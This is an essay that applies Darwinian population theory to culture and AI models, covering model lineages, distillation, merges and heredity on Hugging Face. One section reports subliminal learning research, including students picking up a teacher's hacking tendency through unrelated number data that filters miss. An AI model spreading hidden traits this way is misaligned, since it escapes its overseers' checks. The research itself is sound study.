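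Improvements therefore need another bias in their favour, such as a tendency to copy success. Henrich and Boyd accept that poor copying requires stronger selection, and they think selection in culture is strong enough. This is plausible for some traits, but it has to be checked empirically for each one. The philosopher Tim Lewens also doubts that the evidence for conformist bias is as good as it first appears.

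### Reconstruction instead of copying

The anthropologist Dan Sperber goes further, objecting that people mostly don't copy culture. If a lecturer misspells a word on the board, students who know the word will write it correctly in their notes. A child who learns the word "dog" can imitate its sound but has to work out its meaning, perhaps from a remark about a terrier, and apply it to other dogs but not to cats.

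In these cases, the learner's mind supplies part of the result. If people's minds supply similar things, their versions converge on particular forms, which Sperber calls attractors. For example, people agree about what counts as a typical red largely because their colour vision is similar. The meaning of "indigo" varies more between people because it lacks this support. This tendency to converge, called cultural attraction, can keep a tradition stable even if no one copies it accurately.

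Claidière and colleagues represent this with a table of how many items of each type result from one item of each type in the previous round. They imagine English speakers borrowing the Latin word "data" and pronouncing it either "dar-ta" or "day-ta":

| | New "dar-ta" | New "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" leads to | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" leads to | 0.1 | 5 |

Each pronunciation leads to five more of its own kind. But "day-ta" fits English sound patterns better, so people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta", and the reverse is rare. Even if almost everyone starts out saying "dar-ta", the population settles at 14% "dar-ta" and 86% "day-ta".

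In the Price equation, the selection term favours "dar-ta", the rarer pronunciation, because each "dar-ta" has nine descendants in total and each "day-ta" has 5.1. The inheritance term offsets this because so many descendants of "dar-ta" are "day-ta". When "dar-ta" is at 14%, the two terms are about +0.08 and −0.08 and cancel out. "Day-ta" is more common because of how people transform what they hear, even though selection, as the equation measures it, favours "dar-ta".

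If the off-diagonal figures were close to zero, the table would describe ordinary selection with rare mutations. Claidière and colleagues therefore regard selection as a special case of attraction and ask how much of a trait's success selection explains.

Transmission-chain experiments show that transformation can create structure without selection. One participant learns something from the experimenters, a second learns it from the first, and so on. Within about half a dozen steps, random signals can become a regular language, and random beats can become rhythms like those of real music. As Nettle notes, each participant has exactly one cultural parent and one cultural offspring, so the selection term is zero.

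Defenders of cultural selection can reply, as Godfrey-Smith does for at least some cases, that attraction at the micro-level is compatible with selection at the meso-level. Minds may transform a bow design while good designs still recur more often than bad ones. The transmission chains don't refute this, because they were set up to exclude selection, but they do show that an orderly or well-adapted tradition isn't enough evidence of selection. Lewens likewise argues in *Cultural selection* that selection isn't necessary to explain cultural adaptation, and he combines selection with attraction in hybrid explanations.

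### Intelligent choice and Dennett's history

Selection can work through human choice. Someone who tries two bows and keeps the better one is part of the environment in which bows succeed or fail. But choice can lower S, the extent to which success depends on an item's own traits. In Fiji, Henrich and James Broesch found that people's reputation for growing yams predicted whether others would ask them for advice about fishing. A fishing technique could therefore spread because its user is known for growing yams well.

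A greater difficulty for cultural selection is that people may be intelligent enough to design the improvements themselves. Boyd, Henrich and Peter Richerson argue that people understand too little about their complex tools to have planned them. In their view, improvements accumulate because people pass on good options more often than bad ones, so a population can end up with better tools than any of its members could have designed. Sterelny is sympathetic, but he thinks teaching and apprenticeship often involve considerable understanding. To the extent that he is right, good designs can recur and improve without selection. Godfrey-Smith considers this disagreement more important than the one over whether memes are exact copies.

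Nettle's local running league in north-east England is an extreme case. Over 120 years it has acquired an elaborate and well-adapted set of rules. Runners used to stay together until a final sprint, but after 1950 they raced from start to finish, and later the league added handicaps and divisions. There has only ever been one league, though, so its rules have had no rival versions to compete with. A committee meets after each season, considers complaints and decides what to change, and the alternatives it rejects are never tried.

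In *The De-Darwinizing of Cultural Change*, a talk from 2013, Dennett argues that culture started out very Darwinian and has become less so. The LSE's announcement of another talk that year, *Daniel Dennett/ Kristina Musholt*, describes a move from natural selection of memes to increasingly foresighted invention. Dennett represents this change using Godfrey-Smith's idea of a space with several dimensions, but with different axes. According to Boudry's blog post *Panmemetics?* (2019), the new axes measure how far cultural change is top-down, foresighted and directed. An early word that nobody planned would score low on all three, while a rule drafted by a committee would score high.

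For the Santa Fe workshop, Godfrey-Smith modified Dennett's chart. His axes were comprehension, centralization and saltation (change in large jumps), and he considered culture more Darwinian when all three are low. He added that a highly centralized society can still change by trial and error, but that it then resembles a single learning animal more than an evolving population.

These axes differ from H, S and the other scales. A dog breeder has foresight, for example, but dogs still inherit their traits faithfully and breed more or less often because of them. "De-Darwinizing" also means something different for culture than for cells. Most body cells lost the chance to contribute to the next generation of animals. In culture, the source of new variants has changed instead, and people may copy a deliberately designed meme more than ever. Selection can still explain why one invention spread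 and another didn't, but the inventor's reasoning now largely explains how the invention arose.

Dennett's history also starts at a different point from Godfrey-Smith's imagined sequence, in which people at first copy whatever is common and their behaviours are not yet Darwinian. The two accounts agree only that greater intelligence later makes culture less Darwinian.

### Can a cultural group be an individual?

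Abrantes asks whether human groups with different cultures could be closer to paradigm cases of natural selection than Godfrey-Smith allows. He uses Richerson and Boyd's theory of human evolution, in which conformity makes people within a group more alike and keeps groups different.

Suppose 70% of one village and 30% of another follow a custom. If we score each person 1 for following it and 0 for not, the variance is 0.21 within each village and 0.04 between the village averages. If conformity then makes the custom universal in the first village and eliminates it in the second, the variance within villages falls to zero and the variance between them rises to 0.25. The total variance is still 0.25, but all of it is now between the villages, where selection among groups could act on it.

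Abrantes compares this to the de-Darwinizing of an animal's cells, which also became more uniform. He thinks conformity may also reduce competition within a group, and that punishing wrongdoers and using shared symbols make groups more integrated, which raises I. Copying the majority might therefore help groups form a Darwinian population, even though it keeps behaviours from forming one.

His argument mainly concerns V. He leaves B (the bottleneck) and G (the division between germ line and soma) to later work, and cultural groups probably score lowest on these. When a village splits, many adults usually found the new one together and most of them can have children, so villages score close to buffalo herds on both.

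Godfrey-Smith questions whether cultural groups reproduce at all. In much of what is called cultural group selection, some groups grow or survive while others shrink or disappear, and he treats this as a marginal case. Abrantes suggests that persistence could count as a form of reproduction suited to groups, but this would raise their score only by relaxing the test. A group that lasts for centuries can accumulate changes, but it does not produce several new groups in which different changes could compete.

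### A word and a scientific theory

Comparing two cultural items on every scale is the easiest way to see how such items differ. Nettle contrasts words, which people mostly learn when young and then keep, with scientific ideas, which they continue to revise. For example, he learned a lot of science from his collaborator Melissa Bateson, reworked it and influenced her in turn, so she is one of her own cultural grandparents. The placings below are rough judgements, and the column for words covers their sound, not their meaning.

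| | Sound of a word | Scientific theory |
|---|---|---|
| H, fidelity | High: children imitate what they hear | Lower: scientists rework what they learn |
| V, variation | Many small variants in pronunciation | Many variants, often deliberately designed |
| α, competition | High between two forms with the same meaning | High between theories that contradict each other |
| C, continuity | Fairly high: a slightly shorter form is slightly easier to say | Often low: changing one assumption can undermine the rest |
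| S, own character | Intermediate: ease matters, but so does what others say | Intermediate: accuracy matters, but so does who supports it |
| B, bottleneck | Hard to apply: a word has few parts | Intermediate: a student can rebuild a theory from a short statement |
| G, germ line | Low: anyone's use of a word can teach it | Low: papers, lectures and conversations all pass it on |
| I, integration | Low: one sound can often change alone | High: the parts depend on one another logically |

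The word does better on H and C, and it is usually clearer who learned it from whom. Even so, selection may not shape it. Frequently used words tend to be short, a pattern known as Zipf's law. This could be because learners prefer the shorter of the forms they hear, which would be selection, or because speakers shorten the words they use often, which would be transformation. Nettle thinks both may happen.

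The sound of a single word is also too simple to need much of an origin explanation, like a single position in DNA, which has four possible letters. A theory such as general relativity is complex enough to need an origin explanation, but most of that explanation would be about how physicists reasoned. Selection among theories helps explain which ones scientists came to accept.

Nettle argues that cultural cases vary because people, unlike the machinery that copies DNA, care about what they pass on. That machinery works the same way whatever a stretch of DNA does, so biologists can often ignore its details. People treat a folktale differently from a rule about which side of the road to drive on. The pronunciation of words is therefore Darwinian to a considerable degree, although there is little for selection to build. Word meanings and folktales are more marginal because their stability depends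 so much on reconstruction. The running league is the least Darwinian case, since it has only one member. Cultural groups may vary enough for selection, but the case that they reproduce is weak. Traditional tools such as bows are the best candidates for a paradigm case, since people can copy them, improve them in small steps and compare how well they work. How good a candidate they are depends on how much of the design their makers worked out for themselves.

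## What counts as an individual and as reproduction in AI

Whether culture looks Darwinian depends partly on whether the population consists of people or of the things they learn. AI has more possible kinds of individual, and the choice between them can reverse which of two models counts as more successful. Suppose one company runs a million instances of a model that nobody outside the company can modify. Another company publishes a model that has ten thousand running instances, and outside developers have made 300 derivative models from it. The first model is a hundred times as successful if the population consists of instances, but if it consists of sets of weights, with derivative models as offspring, the first model has no offspring and the second has 300.

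Neither count is wrong, but heredity and fitness have no values until someone specifies the members of the population and which of them are the parents of which.

### Six candidates

Godfrey-Smith starts from a common-sense notion of reproduction, in which a new individual comes into existence, specific earlier individuals are its main cause, and it is of broadly the same kind as they are. This distinguishes reproduction from growth, the appearance of things without definite parents, and the production of waste and artefacts. A company that trains a model has made an artefact, so it has not reproduced, even if the model closely resembles the company's previous one.

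| Candidate | A possible offspring | Its parent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running instance | Another instance | Usually the weights file, not an earlier instance | Most instances lead to no further instances |
| Set of weights | A copy or a derivative model | The weights that someone copied or trained further | An exact copy adds no variation |
| Model version | The next version | The previous version, if it helped to cause the new one | Developers may start again from scratch |
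| Model family | A family that branches off | The family it left | A family usually just gets longer |
| Product | A similar product | The product that someone adapted or imitated | The product can continue while its parts change |
| Firm | A new firm with the same routines | The firm that the routines came from | Firms mostly grow, shrink or close |

A model version is a named release, which may include several sets of weights of different sizes. A family is a series of such releases, like OpenAI's GPT models. A new release extends the series but does not produce a second one.

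Products are harder to classify because their parts can have separate histories. A coding assistant may combine another company's model with its own prompts and tools, and a competing assistant may use the same model with unrelated code. Godfrey-Smith describes a similar case in Pinot meunier, a champagne grape that growers have propagated by cuttings for hundreds of years. Each cutting contains three layers of cells, one of which has a mutation that the others lack. A cell from that layer in a French vine is more closely related to cells in the same layer of a vine in New Zealand than to cells in the neighbouring layer of its own plant. One can still treat both the vine and the coding assistant as individuals, but a family tree of assistants would look different from a family tree of the models inside them.

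In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) observes that firms vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. He thinks AI could change this. If an AI system contained a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions, people could copy the system into a new setting and recruit staff around it, which would create a new firm that resembled the old one.

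Godfrey-Smith uses a relaxed notion of an individual, which requires only that we know "who came from who" and roughly where one individual ends and another begins. Sets of weights meet this standard best, because a file has definite boundaries and usually a definite parent, the file that someone copied or trained further. The other candidates can still be useful, but claims about them need more explanation of what the parent is.

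### A thousand instances from one file

Suppose a company starts a thousand instances from one weights file. This could be reproduction, or it could be the growth of one individual.

Botanists have a similar dispute about plants that spread without sex. They call each separate plant a ramet and the whole set of genetically matching plants a genet. All Red Delicious apple trees, for example, are ramets from one tree in Iowa. Some biologists argue that only genets count as individuals in evolution. The trunks of an aspen grove share roots much as an oak's branches share a trunk, so if the oak is one individual, the grove should be too. Strawberry plants are also connected, by runners that are thinner and easier to break. The ecologist Daniel Janzen extended this argument to dandelions, many of which produce seeds without sex. He regarded all the plants descended asexually from one dandelion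 as "a very large tree" without a trunk. On this view, the thousand instances are scattered parts of one model.

Godfrey-Smith replies that if a new individual had to differ genetically from its parent, a bacterium that divided without mutating would merely have grown. Yet bacteria clearly evolve, and most of their divisions should count as reproduction. He argues that reproduction concerns particular things, and that two exact copies are two particular things even though they belong to the same type. Sometimes it is useful to count both types and particular things. In his textbook *Philosophy of Biology*, Godfrey-Smith remarks that identical twins deserve two votes but may form a single unit in another sense. Similarly, the electricity bill for an AI model depends on how many instances are running, but a developer who repairs a fault in the weights has repaired one model.

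Botanists also idealize when they speak of genetic identity. Using rounded figures, Godfrey-Smith estimates that each division of a human cell introduces about 1.8 small mutations, so two cells that are each 40 divisions from a common ancestor would differ in about 144 places. Instances of an AI model, however many there are, normally have exactly the same weights. They differ in their prompts, any stored memory, and the randomness in how they choose words.

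For evolutionary purposes, what a process can do matters more than whether we call it reproduction. Godfrey-Smith gives the example of a strawberry whose runners produce plants that vary, pass on their differences and produce further plants at different rates. That is enough for Darwinian change, even if we call it growth.

Ordinary instances do not meet this standard. They vary a little, but each new one starts from the file, not from an earlier instance. If one instance finds a better way of writing software, the company does not start more instances like it unless someone saves the method. The instances therefore have a common parent but no offspring, much like worker ants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Individuals* notes that sterile castes depend on the reproductive machinery of others to produce their later members.

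Starting more instances does little by itself to help a set of weights evolve. It can help indirectly if heavy use earns money that pays for derivative models. An agent that starts other instances and gives them its notes is different, because it could have offspring of its own.

### Successors, distilled models and merges

The causal part of Godfrey-Smith's definition suggests a way to check whether an old model is the parent of a new one. We can ask whether the new model would have been different if someone had deleted the old one just before work on the new one began.

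When developers train a new model from scratch with their last model's data and code, its weights begin as random numbers. Deleting the old model's weights beforehand would not have changed the new model, so the old model is more like an older sibling than a parent. The training recipe, meaning the code, data and settings, does have a parent, because developers made it by editing the previous recipe. But if the old model wrote some of the training examples or graded the new model's answers, deleting it beforehand would have changed the new model, so it is at least a partial parent.

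It seems better to regard the recipe as the thing that reproduces and the weights as something it is used to build. The two could also be seen as alternating stages of a single life cycle, since developers test a model, revise the recipe in light of the results and train another model. Ferns have a cycle like this. A leafy fern releases spores, which grow into small, flat plants that look nothing like it, and the sex cells of those plants fuse and grow into leafy ferns. Godfrey-Smith concludes that reproduction does not require each stage to resemble the one before. But the small plant contains fern genes, whereas finished weights do not contain the recipe, so people have to keep the recipe and bring it to the next round.

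Fine-tuning usually gives a clearer answer, because the derivative could not exist in its present form without the original weights. Even so, whether it looks like reproduction depends, oddly, on whether the developer keeps the original files. If the developer trains a copy and keeps the original, there is a parent and an offspring, but if the developer overwrites the original, the same training looks like a change in one continuing individual.

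Distillation means training one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). If a company distils a rival's model into one it has already trained, the student has its own weights and design before distillation begins, and it acquires only some of the teacher's behaviour.

Distilling a teacher model into an already trained student is a lot like what a prion does. A prion, the misshapen protein that causes mad cow disease, makes other proteins with the same amino acid sequence fold the way it does, but it doesn't create them or determine their sequence. Godfrey-Smith finds it "very dubious" that this is reproduction, since the prion only reshapes something that was already there. The same doubt applies to this kind of distillation. If the student instead starts from random weights and learns mostly from the teacher, the case for calling the teacher a parent is much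 stronger.

Merging two models is less ambiguous. In its simplest form, a developer takes two models with the same design and computes a weighted average of every pair of corresponding weights:

θ_new = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B

Here θ_A and θ_B are the parents' weights, and λ is the share that comes from model A. If λ is ½ and a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, it becomes 0.4 in the merged model. Godfrey-Smith points out that sex makes reproduction easy to recognize, because an offspring cannot simply be the continuation of both its parents. The same is true of a merge, which is one of the few cases in AI where there is plainly a new individual with two identifiable parents. However, averaging blends the parents' weights, while sexual reproduction leaves most individual genes intact.

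### Machinery outside the model

Godfrey-Smith divides reproducers into three kinds. Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, can reproduce largely "under their own steam" and have no smaller parts that can do so. Collective reproducers have parts that can themselves reproduce, such as an animal's cells or a herd's members. Scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses and genes, depend on elaborate external machinery to reproduce. This use of "scaffolded" is unrelated to agent scaffolds.

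AI models are scaffolded reproducers. A computer's operating system copies the weights file, and making a derivative model takes chips, training software and usually an engineer. People copy or modify the stored model, which does none of this work itself.

Things that depend on something else to reproduce can still evolve. Retroviruses, such as HIV, depend entirely on the cells they infect. The cell makes both the genetic material and the protein coat of each new virus, and no part of the old virus ends up in the new one except by accident. Godfrey-Smith still counts retroviruses among the paradigm cases because small variations pass reliably from one virus to the next.

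The philosopher James Griesemer has a stricter view of reproduction, which requires an offspring to form from material parts of its parents and to develop the capacity to reproduce during its lifetime. A copied weights file meets neither requirement, because its physical storage does not come from the original and it can be copied again at once. But retroviruses also fail the material requirement, and it is debatable whether they develop. Godfrey-Smith concludes that Griesemer's requirements describe common features of reproduction in living things but are not strictly necessary for evolution. That seems right, given how readily retroviruses evolve.

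Dennett distinguishes formal from material reproduction. In the exchange that Dennett and colleagues published, Godfrey-Smith said that a bacterium to which the biologist Craig Venter had given an artificially constructed genome had "a formal parent and a material parent". A copied model has only a formal parent, the file from which its weights came. The disk that holds the copy came from a factory and could have held any other data.

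### Bottleneck, germ line and integration

Godfrey-Smith designed the B, G and I scales mainly for collective reproducers. A single weight cannot reproduce, so a neural network is not a collective reproducer, and the scales apply to it only by analogy. The analogy is still useful for comparing different ways of making models.

Copying weights involves no bottleneck, because the new file has all its billions of numbers from the start and never passes through a smaller, simpler stage. Fine-tuning also starts with a full-sized network. Training from a short recipe looks more like a bottleneck, since the network has to acquire its organization again from random numbers.

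Pinot meunier shows why growing from a single cell matters for selection. Because each cutting includes all three cell layers, the mutation has stayed in its own layer. Had the vine grown from a single mutated cell, the mutation could have affected the development of the whole plant, as one in a fertilized egg can. Selection could then have acted on the reorganized plant as a unit.

A developer who fine-tunes a model can shift every weight but cannot easily change basic choices such as the number of layers or how the model divides text into fragments. Someone who trains from scratch can change either with a few lines of code, and the whole network will form differently. Selection among training recipes can therefore change features that selection among fine-tuned copies mostly leaves unchanged. However, training a large model from scratch takes far more computation than fine-tuning it, so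 the method with the tightest bottleneck also allows the fewest rounds of selection.

Whether the recipe is small depends on whether it includes the training text. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each, and its training text consists of 10 trillion fragments of about four bytes each. The weights occupy 200 gigabytes and the text 40 terabytes, 200 times as much. Developers select the text carefully and often reuse it, so it is part of what one recipe inherits from another, even if it also resembles the soil and air from which an oak grows, which nobody counts as part of the acorn. Retraining thus deserves an intermediate score for B, higher than that of copying but well below that of an animal that starts from one cell.

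Where AI models fall on the germ-line scale, G, depends on how a company handles them. If the company makes all new versions from one master file and discards users' conversations, the running instances resemble soma, or body cells, because nothing an instance picks up reaches the next version. If the company trains on those conversations, some of what the instances pick up is passed on. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* describes today's language models this way, as systems that accumulate information from users and data and keep improvements through retraining. Rainey compares this to the inheritance of acquired characteristics.

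Publishing the weights also lowers G, because anyone who downloads a copy can make a derivative from it, so no particular copy is the germ line. In this respect a published model is more like an aspen, which can send up new stems from many parts of its roots, than like most animals, which reproduce through a separate germ line.

The comparison with soma is limited because body cells lost much of their ability to compete when animals evolved, whereas ordinary instances don't divide and never had that ability.

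Integration (I) is high within a set of weights, because a single weight has no function apart from the others. It is lower for an AI product, because companies can often replace the model behind an assistant without rewriting the rest, and other people can copy the model, the prompts and the tools separately. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, also reproduce partly on their own schedule, but they can no longer live outside the cell. Most parts of an AI product, by contrast, can work in other products. A firm has a clear division of labour, but its members can leave, so its integration is probably somewhere in between.

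### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey proposes a larger candidate for an individual, a person together with an AI system. He starts from transitions in individuality, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a new individual. Some transitions unite relatives, as when single cells evolved into animals. Others unite different kinds of organism, as when two microbes merged to form complex cells and one became the mitochondrion.

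Such transitions are puzzling because selection among groups requires groups that already reproduce, so it cannot explain how groups first came to do so. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, answers that the environment can initially provide the means of reproduction. He imagines bacteria that form mats around reeds in a pond. When one mat collapses, cells from another drift over and start a new mat on the vacant reed. The mats have in effect reproduced, although the bacteria have no adaptation for making new mats.

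He supports this with an experiment on red and green bacteria. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put mixtures of the two into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest, using a sample of about 100 cells for each new community. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities with the most even mix of colours, both types persisted. Selection among communities had overcome selection among cells, but only because the experimenters controlled which communities reproduced.

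Rainey thinks laws or customs could do the same for people and AI. He sets out these conditions:

- Everyone has an AI device that adapts to its user.
- The interaction between person and device affects how many children the person has.
- When people have children, they copy the contents of their device to a device for the child.

The pair would then vary, reproduce and pass on its traits, even though the device cannot reproduce by itself. With continued selection, Rainey expects people and devices to become so dependent on each other that they no longer need the rule. This last step has the least support, because the experiment began with communities that had no way of regulating their own mixture, and the evidence that they would evolve one comes from theoretical models.

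He considers the objection that people also depend on hammers. He replies that AI learns from its user and responds in real time, so the two can adapt to each other much faster. That difference is real, but it concerns speed. Joint inheritance is what would make the pair a Darwinian individual, and a hammer that parents leave to their children meets that condition better than an assistant that each person subscribes to separately.

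Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, brought the idea to a wider audience. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), they see early signs of this in AI's influence on careers and the choice of partners, the way people and AI shape each other, and growing dependence. They suggest that humans might one day provide reproduction and energy while AI handles information. These signs bear on how integrated people and AI are, but they are not evidence that the pair reproduces.

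Rainey's 2026 paper clarifies this distinction by describing three routes. In the first, which he calls "persistence without descent", AI systems do not reproduce but influence which people do. He thinks current language models broadly fit this description. In the second, AI systems evolve as their own lineages and form partnerships with humans. In the third, children inherit AI from their parents. Only the second and third routes could give rise to composites that reproduce, and he regards the third as the clearest candidate.

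If such a composite did evolve, Rainey sees no guarantee that humans would control it. One of the microbes in the ancient merger gave rise to the cell's nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which lost most of its genes. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they made the AI, because selection on the composite would not depend on where its parts came from. Hochberg, however, says such a change would not necessarily be threatening.

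The proposal is openly speculative, and its weakest point is inheritance. Suppose a child received the contents of a parent's assistant, but the supplier's updates replaced a tenth of the remaining inherited contents each year. After 25 years, only about 7% would be left to pass on. Families that use the same few models would also have similar AI, so selection would have little variation to act on. A strict rule of the kind Rainey describes could remove both obstacles, but someone would have to enforce it for generations.

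Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, considers it unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages could enter such a transition, and instead proposes organizations that replicate. This has an advantage over inheritance within families because people could copy an organization's AI systems and routines much faster than they could raise a child, which could allow many rounds of selection within one human generation.

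## Heredity and variation between AI systems

Sets of weights have the clearest parents of the possible individuals in AI, so it makes sense to score them first on H, the fidelity of heredity, and V, the abundance of variation. In bacteria, DNA copying largely determines both scores, since its rare mistakes supply new variants. With AI models, people copy the weights in one step and change them in another, and the two steps differ greatly in fidelity.

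### Copying a file and making a successor

According to figures cited by Boudry and Friederich, the machinery that copies DNA initially gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong. Proofreading and repair then correct most of these mistakes, and in organisms with complex cells the final rate is generally no more than one in 10 billion.

The error rate for copying computer files varies with the equipment and with disturbances such as cosmic rays. A model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 1.6 trillion bits. If computers copied bits only as accurately as cells copy DNA, each copy would contain about 160 wrong bits. In practice, software can calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole file, and reject any copy whose checksum doesn't match. People can therefore copy a model a million times without creating a new variant.

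Heredity is much looser between successive versions of an AI system than between copies of one version. A developer preparing a successor may change the training text, the size of the network and the training method all at once. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to change partly through such leaps, in which designers replace large parts of a system, whereas organisms mostly change through small modifications and recombination. They also complain that Hendrycks left unclear whether AI's mutations are copying errors or deliberate changes by designers. File copying is so accurate that the errors can hardly matter, so nearly all heritable differences must come from developers' changes and from randomness in training.

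Accurate file copying and rapid change between versions do not together show that AI has both high H and high V. Fine-tuning comes closest to combining copying with change, because the developer starts from an exact copy and then alters it.

### How much error selection can tolerate

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate copying must be for selection to preserve a sequence. Suppose the sequence has L units and copying changes each unit with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is then (1 − u)^L. If the original sequence leaves σ copies for every one that an altered sequence leaves, it can persist only if

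σ(1 − u)^L > 1, or approximately u < ln σ / L

This limit is called the error threshold. A 200-word text that people copy twice as often as any altered version survives only if fewer than about 0.35% of its words (ln 2 / 200) change per copy. At an error rate of 0.2%, 67% of copies are perfect, and the text leaves 1.34 perfect copies for every copy that an altered version leaves. At 1%, only 13% are perfect, and the text leaves 0.27 perfect copies for every copy of an altered version, so it disappears despite being copied more often.

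Even if people copied the original ten times as often, the threshold would rise only to about 1.15%. The text's length matters more than the size of the advantage, since doubling the length halves the threshold. At DNA's final error rate, a twofold advantage could preserve a sequence of almost 7 billion letters.

AI models do not fit well with the calculation's assumptions that any change destroys the advantage and that changes are blind. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to most of the weights in two language models. The models could still follow instructions when the noise was 10% to 15% as large as the weights' usual spread, so small changes to the weights need not destroy a model's abilities.

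Developers change a model deliberately to improve it, and they can go back to the old version if a change fails. A line of models can therefore keep improving even when each version differs greatly from the last. But in that case, the developers' knowledge explains much of the improvement that selection would otherwise have to explain.

### Family resemblance on Hugging Face

The largest body of evidence on descent comes from Hugging Face, the main public website for sharing models. Developers who upload a derivative there can record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) presents data on 1.86 million models and uses these records to draw family trees. One tree begins with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Developers made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, but only two of the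 18 have derivatives of their own. Some other families span nearly 40 generations.

Laufer and colleagues measured resemblance by comparing the models' metadata, the labels that record details such as a model's licence, task and languages. They counted the terms in each model's labels, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated how similar the weighted counts were. Fine-tuned models from the same family were considerably more alike than models chosen at random. This satisfies Lewontin's heredity condition as far as labels are concerned.

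Two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more like each other than either was like the parent. Random mutation would normally do the opposite. If each offspring had a 15% chance of changing a trait at random, it would match its parent 85% of the time, while two siblings would match only a little over 72% of the time. Siblings can be more like each other than like their parent only if they tend to change in the same way. Suppose nine out of ten derivatives of a multilingual model list only English. Each has a 10% chance of matching the parent, but two siblings have an 82% chance of matching each other.

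Changes in individual traits have a direction. Among about 320,000 recorded cases of descent, 15% involved a change of licence, usually from restrictive or commercial to more permissive. The listed task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes fit a single ordering of tasks. Derivatives tend to list fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English, and their documentation is about half as long.

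Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect market pressure and developers' habits. They may be right, but such pressure need not amount to selection. If derivatives differ from their parents in a consistent direction, the change belongs to the second term of the Price equation, which covers inheritance. English could take over even if English-only models had no more derivatives than other models, just as "day-ta" displaced "dar-ta" because people altered the pronunciation they heard.

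Labels are also a poor substitute for behaviour, since a derivative with a new licence may answer every question as its parent did. Software fills in some of the information, and about 30% of derivatives have documentation containing phrases like "automatically generated", so siblings may look alike partly because their developers used the same tools. The records also leave out undeclared parents and models that companies keep private. The study is good evidence that developers make similar changes to related models, but it doesn't measure how faithfully derivatives inherit a model's behaviour.

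### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In a 2025 study of distillation, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student model can acquire a teacher's behavioural trait from data with no apparent connection to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a model to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the copy often mentioned cats more than it had before fine-tuning.

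More useful traits can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on unrelated data from a skilled teacher raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. Other students, trained only on number sequences from a teacher that tended to hack, attempted to hack in 58.3% of trials on a separate task. But the students never matched their teachers.

The inheritance can also be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student often becomes more likely to show related traits as well as the teacher's own. For example, if a teacher's favourite colour is emerald, its student might name another green more often. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also questions what the animal experiments show. If a student of an owl-loving teacher mentions owls more often, it may have acquired the preference or only the concept of an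 owl.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it a fragile by-product of LoRA, a common method of training adapters. In one of their tests with Qwen, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the student had the same standing instructions as in training, but only to 12.9% without them. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe obtained preferences of almost 100% in a version of that model.

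Hadley and Gultepe argue that the teacher and student must start from the same weights, because the connection between an animal and certain numbers is an accident of those weights. As evidence, they report that adding identical noise to the teacher and student, which should create more such accidents, made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in the model Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how closely related two models have to be for a student to pick up its teacher's preference for an animal. They used small Pythia language models that differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They compared each student with control students taught by a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the teacher's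 animal, and how much more likely they were.

| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but close relatives transmit the trait far more strongly. Tang and colleagues also obtained the effect when they trained all of a student's weights, so it isn't always a by-product of LoRA. Part of the effect may come simply from how often each number appears in the teacher's lists. When they replaced the lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

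Distillation can thus pass on traits that nobody meant to copy, including ones that a filter on the data would miss. This gives AI a second channel of inheritance besides copying weights. Distillation is much less faithful, and its fidelity depends on the models, the training method and even the instructions used. Subtle traits of this kind pass mainly between models of the same family. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports transfer across families when the teacher answers a broad range of queries, which leaves more room for ordinary meaning to carry the trait.

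### Where new variation comes from

Randomness in training is one source of variation. The Pythia models that differ only in their starting weights learned from the same text in the same order, yet they barely transmitted preferences to one another, so they must have developed different internal structures. But V should count only differences that could affect how often people copy a model, and two models with very different internal structures can give users much the same answers.

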